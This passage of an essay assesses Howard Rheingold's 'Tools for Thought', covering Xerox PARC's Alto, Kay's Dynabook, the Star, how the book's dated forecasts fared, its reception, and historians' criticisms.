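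Taylor gave differing accounts of who had argued for a computer that "didn't run faster at night". He told Rheingold that the time-sharing veterans had insisted on it, but in 2008 he thought he had used the argument himself to win them over.

Rheingold compares the Alto's main memory with that of later small computers, giving every figure in "K". For those computers, K means 1,024 eight-bit bytes. According to the Computer History Museum's transcript, however, the Alto's 64K referred to sixteen-bit words, so its memory was twice as large as the comparison implies.

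| Machine | Rheingold's figure | In bytes | Alto's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alto, 1974 | 64K | 131,072 | |
| Altair, 1975 | ¼K | 256 | 512 times |
| Apple, 1977 | 8K | 8,192 | 16 times |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 16K | 16,384 | 8 times |

The Alto needed this much memory because its screen was bit-mapped, with one bit in memory controlling whether each dot was on or off. Rheingold puts the screen at about half a million dots, which would take about 62,500 bytes, nearly half of the memory. If the Alto had really had only 64K bytes, the picture would have left almost no room for programs.

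Taylor told Rheingold that the group expected all this memory to cost $7,000 in 1974 and about $35 ten years later, a fall by a factor of 200. Under Rheingold's "rule of two", computer power doubles every two years, which would have cut the price by a factor of only 32 in a decade, to about $219. To reach $35, the price had to halve roughly every sixteen months. Memory chips did get cheaper about that fast. By 1984, sixteen common chips held as much as the first Alto and cost around $50. But Taylor was recalling the forecast in the early 1980s, when he could already see how prices were falling, so the $35 figure may be more exact than the group's original forecast.

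Bob Metcalfe's team built the network, Ethernet, which works like a telephone party line. A computer listens to the cable before sending and, if the line is busy, waits and tries again. Rheingold says the purpose was to keep people with their own computers from becoming isolated. *Role Models*, a chapter the journalist Robert X. Cringely wrote in 1991 for his history of the personal computer industry, gives a more practical reason, which is compatible with Rheingold's. PARC's new laser printers printed at such high resolution that sending them one page took almost fifteen minutes. Ethernet cut this to twelve seconds.

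### Kay's fantasy amplifier

Alan Kay wanted a computer for children. As a graduate student in Utah, he had helped design a desktop machine called FLEX, which in his words "users found repellent to learn". Then he saw the work of Seymour Papert at MIT, whose LOGO language let children draw by giving commands to a "turtle", at first a small robot with a pen. If the drawing came out wrong, they looked for the mistake in their instructions and tried again. Kay began to imagine the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer that an eight-year-old could use for words, pictures and music.

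The Dynabook needed a new programming language, so Kay's group at PARC created Smalltalk. Programs in most languages of the time were lists of steps for the computer to carry out in order. A Smalltalk program consists of objects that send one another messages, and each object behaves like a small computer. To enlarge a box on the screen, a child sends the box a message telling it to grow. The box contains the instructions for growing, so she doesn't need to know them.

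Kay called what he was building a "fantasy amplifier". By fantasy he meant a world simpler and easier to control than the real one. A child who sets the rules of such a world and watches what happens is practising for the more complicated world outside. Middle-school pupils used Smalltalk on Altos to design typefaces and animate cartoons. Rheingold also retells Kay's story of an artist who began by copying what he had done on paper and went on to make designs he couldn't have made on paper. This is good evidence that people who weren't programmers could use the system and enjoy it, but Rheingold offers no evidence that the children became better at anything else.

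Kay's supporters and Taylor disagree about where the personal computer came from. Maxwell (2006), in *Tracing the Dynabook*, finds its origins in Kay's educational vision and says that desktop computing did not begin as a tool for office workers. Taylor told the Computer History Museum that the Dynabook never existed, and that Kay contributed some design ideas and paid for some of the first Altos but did not design the machine. Rheingold avoids the dispute by giving each man his own chapter. The Alto is "the first personal computer" in Taylor's chapter and an "interim Dynabook" in Kay's. Wesley Clark had built a desk-sized personal machine years before either man started.

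### Xerox and the Star

In April 1981 Xerox announced the Star, a commercial successor to the Alto. It ran three times as fast as the Alto and cost about $16,000. Xerox sold it as part of an office system with shared filing, printing and mail, but it failed. Two years before the announcement, Larry Tesler had demonstrated the Alto to Steve Jobs of Apple at PARC, and Tesler soon moved to Apple. Apple's Lisa and Macintosh then brought windows and the mouse to a much larger market.

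Rheingold blames Xerox's marketing managers for being slow to turn prototypes into products, and its top management for not understanding that PARC had put them ten years ahead. He also says that in 1981 most office workers had no idea what the Star was for, and that nothing yet existed to support such machines, as if someone had invented the car before there were roads or petrol stations. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if offices weren't ready for the Star in 1981, Xerox would hardly have done better by selling it sooner. Charles Simonyi, who had worked on the Alto's word processor, makes roughly this point in Rheingold's next chapter, saying that nobody could blame Xerox in 1973 for failing to see that it was ten years ahead of an industry that did not exist until 1975.

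The prices support Simonyi. According to *Role Models*, the parts for an Alto cost $10,000 in 1973, so Xerox would have had to charge at least $25,000 for it, while the personal computers people bought a few years later cost about $3,000. The Alto also had no program like the spreadsheet, which people bought computers just to run. Cringely concludes that Xerox probably made the right business decision in ignoring most of PARC's work. Xerox did make money from the laser printer, a PARC invention that Rheingold hardly mentions. Michael Hiltzik's history *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) credits the printer with repaying the cost of the whole centre many times over.

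The Star is a different case because by then there was a market. Taylor told the Computer History Museum that Xerox recruited its sales force from copier salesmen, and that only the unsuccessful ones were willing to move. A customer at Georgia Tech said he knew more about the Star than the people trying to sell it to him. Taylor also described a demonstration of the Alto for Xerox's executives and their wives in Florida in about 1977. The wives tried the machines while the men stood against the wall, and someone suggested that the men thought typing was secretarial work. The story is appealing, but Taylor was still angry with Xerox thirty years later, and neither his 2008 account nor Rheingold's book includes a response from the company's management.

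Later recollections are no more reliable. Taylor said in 2008 that Xerox had built between 4,000 and 5,000 Altos. A footnote to the transcript corrects this to about 60 of the original model and 1,500 of the redesigned one, which is close to Rheingold's figure of 1,500. Rheingold is generally reliable about what the machines could do, where he had papers to check and an Alto on his desk. He is less reliable about who persuaded whom and why the money stopped. His sources had seen their ideas succeed or were still waiting for them to, and they remembered fewer accidents and quarrels than there had been. ARC's quarrels were recorded in the Journal, the part of NLS that he describes at greatest length, but nothing in his chapter suggests that he read it.

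## How the forecasts fared and how readers received the book

Admirers now praise Rheingold mainly for his foresight, but one of his first reviewers complained that the book had hardly any. Russ Lockwood (1985), writing in the September issue of *Creative Computing*, quoted the subtitle, *The People and Ideas Behind the Next Computer Revolution*, and said that "nothing could be further from the truth". He called the book "yet another history of the computer". He thought it was well researched and focused more on people than other such books, but wrote that it "plods along at a steady pace".

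The online copy of the review ends with a grade of D, which is harsh for a book that Lockwood expected to leave some readers "enlightened". Lockwood may not have given the grade himself, because at least one commercial magazine index of the time added letter grades to the reviews it listed.

Lockwood exaggerates when he says the book deals almost entirely with the past, since the last six chapters are about people still working on their projects in 1985. But the forecasts with dates fill only a few paragraphs, so a reader who bought the book to learn about the next revolution had some reason to feel cheated.

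Other reviews from 1985 are hard to find, though some may survive in newspapers and journals that never went online. The book isn't in the contents lists for the July or Fall issues of *Whole Earth Review* (1985), a magazine that Rheingold later edited and an obvious place for a review. One short notice in a computer magazine isn't enough to show how readers in general received the book when it came out.

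### Five forecasts with deadlines

Most of the book's forecasts have no date, so they can't be checked against a deadline. Some of the dated ones are too vague to check, such as the prediction that by the turn of the century our whole environment would take on "a kind of intelligence of its own". The five below are definite enough to compare with figures. Rheingold makes the first three in chapter one, two of them on the assumption that some of the people in his book will keep predicting accurately. The other two are Taylor's, from chapter ten.

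| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people form new kinds of communities by computer | 1996–97 | Internet users passed 200 million in 1999 |
| A telephone chip outperforms anything the Defense Department could buy in 1985 | About 2000 | A phone matched the fastest computer of 1985 in about 2011 |
| Every schoolchild has the world's written knowledge in a pocket | About 2000 | Some children have a large part of it |
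| A desktop machine runs twice as fast as the biggest supercomputer of 1984 | 1989 | Desktop machines reached this speed in about 2000 |
| Online communities affect the wider population | 1993–2003 | They did so in the United States by 2001 |

The first deadline is the year the first-graders of 1985 would leave high school. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that there were 74 million internet users in 1996 and 117 million in 1997. The Source had a little over 25,000 subscribers when Rheingold was writing, so a forecast that was off by only two or three years is impressive.

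But he predicted that these people would join together in communities, so someone who only looked up train times online in 1999 would not count. Nobody counted the members of online communities worldwide. Facebook alone reached 200 million users in 2009, and forums, mailing lists and chat rooms had attracted many people before then. The stricter forecast therefore probably came true between 1999 and 2009.

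Taylor's forecast on the same subject was the most accurate of the five. In 1983 he thought that online communities might need another ten or twenty years of hard work before they truly affected the wider population. In 2001 the Pew Internet Project found that 84 per cent of American internet users, about 90 million people, had used the internet to contact a group or get information from one. However, his ten-year range was easier to get right than a single year would have been, and the evidence covers only one rich country.

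Taylor did much worse on hardware, which was supposed to be the predictable part. In 1984, while setting up a laboratory at Digital Equipment Corporation, he challenged Rheingold to come to his office in five years and see a desktop machine twice as fast as the biggest supercomputer then made. The Cray X-MP of that year could do at most about 800 million calculations a second on numbers with a decimal point, so the desktop machine would have to do about 1.6 billion.

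Even if a good desktop machine of 1984 could do a million, a generous estimate, it would have to become 1,600 times faster by 1989, doubling its speed every five or six months. Just before he prints the challenge, Rheingold remarks that the "rule of two" still holds, apparently without calculating that doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain in five years and doesn't reach 1.6 billion until about 2005.

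Computers improved faster than the rule of two predicted but much more slowly than Taylor had promised. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer because it could exceed a billion calculations a second, although on less precise numbers than the Cray used. Taylor correctly expected each workstation to contain several processors working together. His new colleagues soon built such a machine, the Firefly, and nearly all desktop computers now work this way.

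The forecast about the telephone chip took longer still to come true. A typical mobile phone of 2000 could carry out perhaps ten or twenty million simple instructions a second, far fewer than one Cray. In 2011 the computer scientist Jack Dongarra found that an iPad 2 was about as fast as the Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, and Apple put the same processor in a phone that autumn. Rheingold presumably meant the best single machine the Defense Department could buy. Read literally, his comparison is with every machine it could buy, added together, which would push the date later.

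Rheingold's forecast about the schoolchild's pocket went wrong for a different reason. Copyright and household income limited access to written knowledge, and faster chips would not have removed either obstacle. Rheingold left both out when he wrote that the limits of the technology were "not in the hardware but in our minds". In 2000 Wikipedia did not exist and Google had not begun to scan books. A child with a phone can now consult an encyclopedia much larger than any printed one, but not all written knowledge. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. It has scanned tens of millions of them but shows only snippets of most that are still in copyright, and in 2011 a US judge rejected a settlement that would have let it sell full access to many out-of-print books. The forecast also covered "every schoolchild", but UNICEF and the International Telecommunication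 Union estimated in 2020 that two-thirds of people aged three to seventeen had no internet connection at home.

He was also wrong about what people would need to learn. He told readers to forget "computer literacy" and expected the skills of the college class of 1999 to have little to do with operating computers. In 1997 European computer societies set up a foundation to run the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in using word processors, spreadsheets and similar software. Millions of people later studied for it.

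### The reporting from the bulletin boards

Rheingold's descriptions of people online have lasted better than the dates he predicted. In chapter fourteen, he dials into Sunrise, a New Jersey bulletin board, under the name Johnny Jupiter. The operator, who goes by Clyde Ghost Monster, breaks in to chat, and Rheingold finds Clyde fascinating. Weeks later he learns that Clyde is a sixteen-year-old girl who runs the board from a computer in her bedroom.

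On The Source, Rheingold reads *Sourcetrek*, an electronic magazine much like a later blog. David Hughes of Colorado publishes his opinions, poems and stories there. Subscribers can reply to him by electronic mail, and the menu shows how many times they have read each piece.

Rheingold's numbers for bulletin boards were too low. He thought there were at least hundreds in 1984 and would soon be thousands. By 1994, according to an estimate in the magazine *InfoWorld*, the United States alone had 60,000, with 17 million users. Most of the boards closed within a few years as their users moved to the web.

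He also expected, correctly, that growth would bring prices down and let more people like Hughes publish. In December 1996 America Online began to charge $19.95 for a month of unlimited use, about what The Source had charged for one to three hours. But The Source had paid its writers a share of the hourly charges subscribers ran up while reading them, and a flat monthly fee removed that means of payment. Nelson had planned similar royalties for Xanadu, but the web spread without them.

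The chapter takes one of its hopes from Hiltz and Turoff, who wrote in 1978 of communities where age, gender, race and appearance would matter less than what a person had to say. Clyde's case supports them, at least for strangers who type to each other under false names. Lisa Nakamura's *Cybertypes* (2002) casts doubt even on this, because she found people playing racial stereotypes in text-only worlds. Later networks asked for real names and photographs.

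### Machine intelligence

Rheingold's claim that no machine would replace the human mind "in the foreseeable future" was right for the 1990s, the period he was trying to foresee, and for many years afterwards. It is much less certain in 2026. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still choose most of the problems, so "replace" is too strong for what has happened so far. But Licklider expected people to set the goals only "in the early years", and he judged the question better than Rheingold, who put it aside.

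In chapter thirteen Rheingold asks whether computers will extend our minds or evolve into "a new kind of intelligent species". He quotes Barr's forecast that intelligent systems will someday know more than any individual about what is happening in a multinational company or a city, and will be able to explain each person's part in it. The forecast looks plausible now, but not because of expert systems like Barr's. The market for those shrank badly in the late 1980s, and the AI systems of 2026 learned mostly from huge collections of text.

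### Rheingold looks back

For the 2000 edition, Rheingold revisited Engelbart, Taylor, Kay, Laurel and Barr. Licklider had died in 1990. Rheingold did not revisit Nelson, which is a pity because by 1999 Xanadu could be compared with the web. Engelbart had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1997, while Laurel's company Purple Moon, which made computer games for girls, had closed in early 1999.

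Jorge Arango (2021), a designer, wrote in an overview on his website that it was enlightening to see how far the efforts of the people in the book had advanced "(or not)" since 1985. He also reports that Rheingold admits in the afterword that prediction is hard. The free web text stops at chapter fourteen, so its readers get the forecasts but not the afterword, in which Rheingold revisits them.

Rheingold began to have doubts well before 1999. In 1985 he suggested that Marshall McLuhan might be a better prophet than George Orwell for a world with computers everywhere. The last chapter of *The Virtual Community* (1993), "Disinformocracy", takes Orwell's view more seriously and considers how governments and companies could use networks to watch and manipulate people. In *Net Smart* (2012) he taught the skills people need online, starting with control of their own attention. This was a kind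 of computer literacy, which he had earlier told readers to forget. He was still discussing attention as a form of literacy in early 2025, with Garfield, in *Howard Rheingold on Lucid Life Online*.

Rheingold told The Informed Life (2022), Arango's podcast, that the web had changed the course of mind-augmenting technology. A comparison with Engelbart's NLS supports this. The web gave the public Engelbart's links, but early browsers had nothing like his shared Journal or his ways of collapsing a document to its first lines. People could use a browser without training as members of a team. The web was much easier to learn than NLS and reached far more people, most of whom used it to read and shop.

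In *AI for IA*, a message to a mailing list about people teaching one another, Rheingold (2024) revived the old pairing of artificial intelligence with intelligence amplification. In the title, AI is a means of amplifying thought, the role he gave computers in 1985.

### "Remarkably prescient"

This phrase comes from the publisher's description of the 2000 edition, which is advertising. Roblog's *Howard Rheingold's Tools for Thought* (2022) uses the same two words and supports them with a long quotation from the end of the book. In that passage, Rheingold says that models for predicting the future soon fail and that people should get used to "expecting the unexpected". This is sensible advice but odd evidence that he predicted well. The notes to an interview on podcast.show (2023) call several of his books "highly prescient", but notes introducing a guest tend to be complimentary.

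Arango is more careful, and finds Rheingold prescient "at times". He thinks the patriarchs and pioneers are the right people to study but has doubts about the infonauts. He excuses Rheingold for including them because their work probably looked promising in the early 1980s. When Arango first came across the book in 2004, he expected it to explain how computers extend the mind. He didn't come away with a deeper understanding of that, but he considers the book an excellent "what-happened book".

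Thirty-six years earlier, Lockwood had also wanted something other than the history Rheingold wrote. Their agreement carries some weight because Lockwood was a brisk reviewer, while Arango was a sympathetic reader who later interviewed Rheingold. Arango's complaint is a little unfair, because Engelbart's example of the typewriter and the memo does explain how a tool could change thinking. But Rheingold puts the explanation in the middle of Engelbart's life story, where readers can easily mistake it for another episode.

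Technologists took up the phrase "tools for thought" again around 2020, often as a name for note-taking software. Rheingold's *Videos* page lists a 2021 interview for Notion, a company that makes such software, and a 2022 talk for a series called Tools for Thought Rocks. These invitations show that people in the field knew of him. The phrase's popularity is weaker evidence of this, because the biologist C. H. Waddington had already published a book called *Tools for Thought* in 1977.

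Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen, who design tools for thought, judged the whole tradition less favourably in a 2019 essay, *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* They call the story of visionary pioneers in the 1960s and 1970s part of computing's "origin myth", and find that computers have so far changed thinking much less than writing did. They are assessing the tradition rather than Rheingold's book, but their judgement goes against his largest forecast, that computers would have at least as great an effect as printing.

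Few comments on the book by the people in it are available. Bootstrap Institute's *Doug Engelbart's Colloquium at Stanford* includes a biography of Rheingold that lists *Tools for Thought* among his works. This suggests that he and Engelbart stayed on good terms, but it doesn't show whether Engelbart thought the chapter was accurate. Some younger admirers of Engelbart, including university teachers, discovered him through the book.

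### What historians object to

Historians have criticized the kind of history Rheingold wrote more than *Tools for Thought* itself. In "The Histories of Computing(s)" (2005), Michael Mahoney objected to telling the history of computing as a single line of descent from the early machines. He argued that scientists, businesses and armies each adopted the computer for their own purposes, and that each group needs its own history. Thomas Haigh's 2014 column "Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer" disputes the habit of tracing the computer back to Turing's 1936 paper, where Rheingold's argument starts, though neither Haigh nor Mahoney criticizes Rheingold by name.

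Fred Turner discusses Rheingold in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), but mostly for his later writing on virtual communities. Turner shows that Rheingold belonged to the circle around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, whose members helped give computers their reputation as tools of personal freedom while also reporting on them as journalists. Rheingold was only entering that circle when *Tools for Thought* was published, so this criticism applies to the book only in part.

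Joy Lisi Rankin's *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018) offers the clearest alternative to Rheingold's account. She tells the story of time-sharing through students and teachers in New Hampshire, Minnesota and Illinois who wrote programs, played games and sent messages on shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s. In her account these users helped create personal computing, whereas Rheingold's pioneers mostly design it for them. His pages on Clyde and Hughes, among the best in the book, come closest to her approach.

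The objection to stories about exceptional individuals is weaker against Rheingold's chapters on ARPA, where he makes clear who paid for the work. Arango concluded from the book that the visionaries who got furthest had significant backing, especially from governments, and that many of the key inventions would probably not have happened without it.
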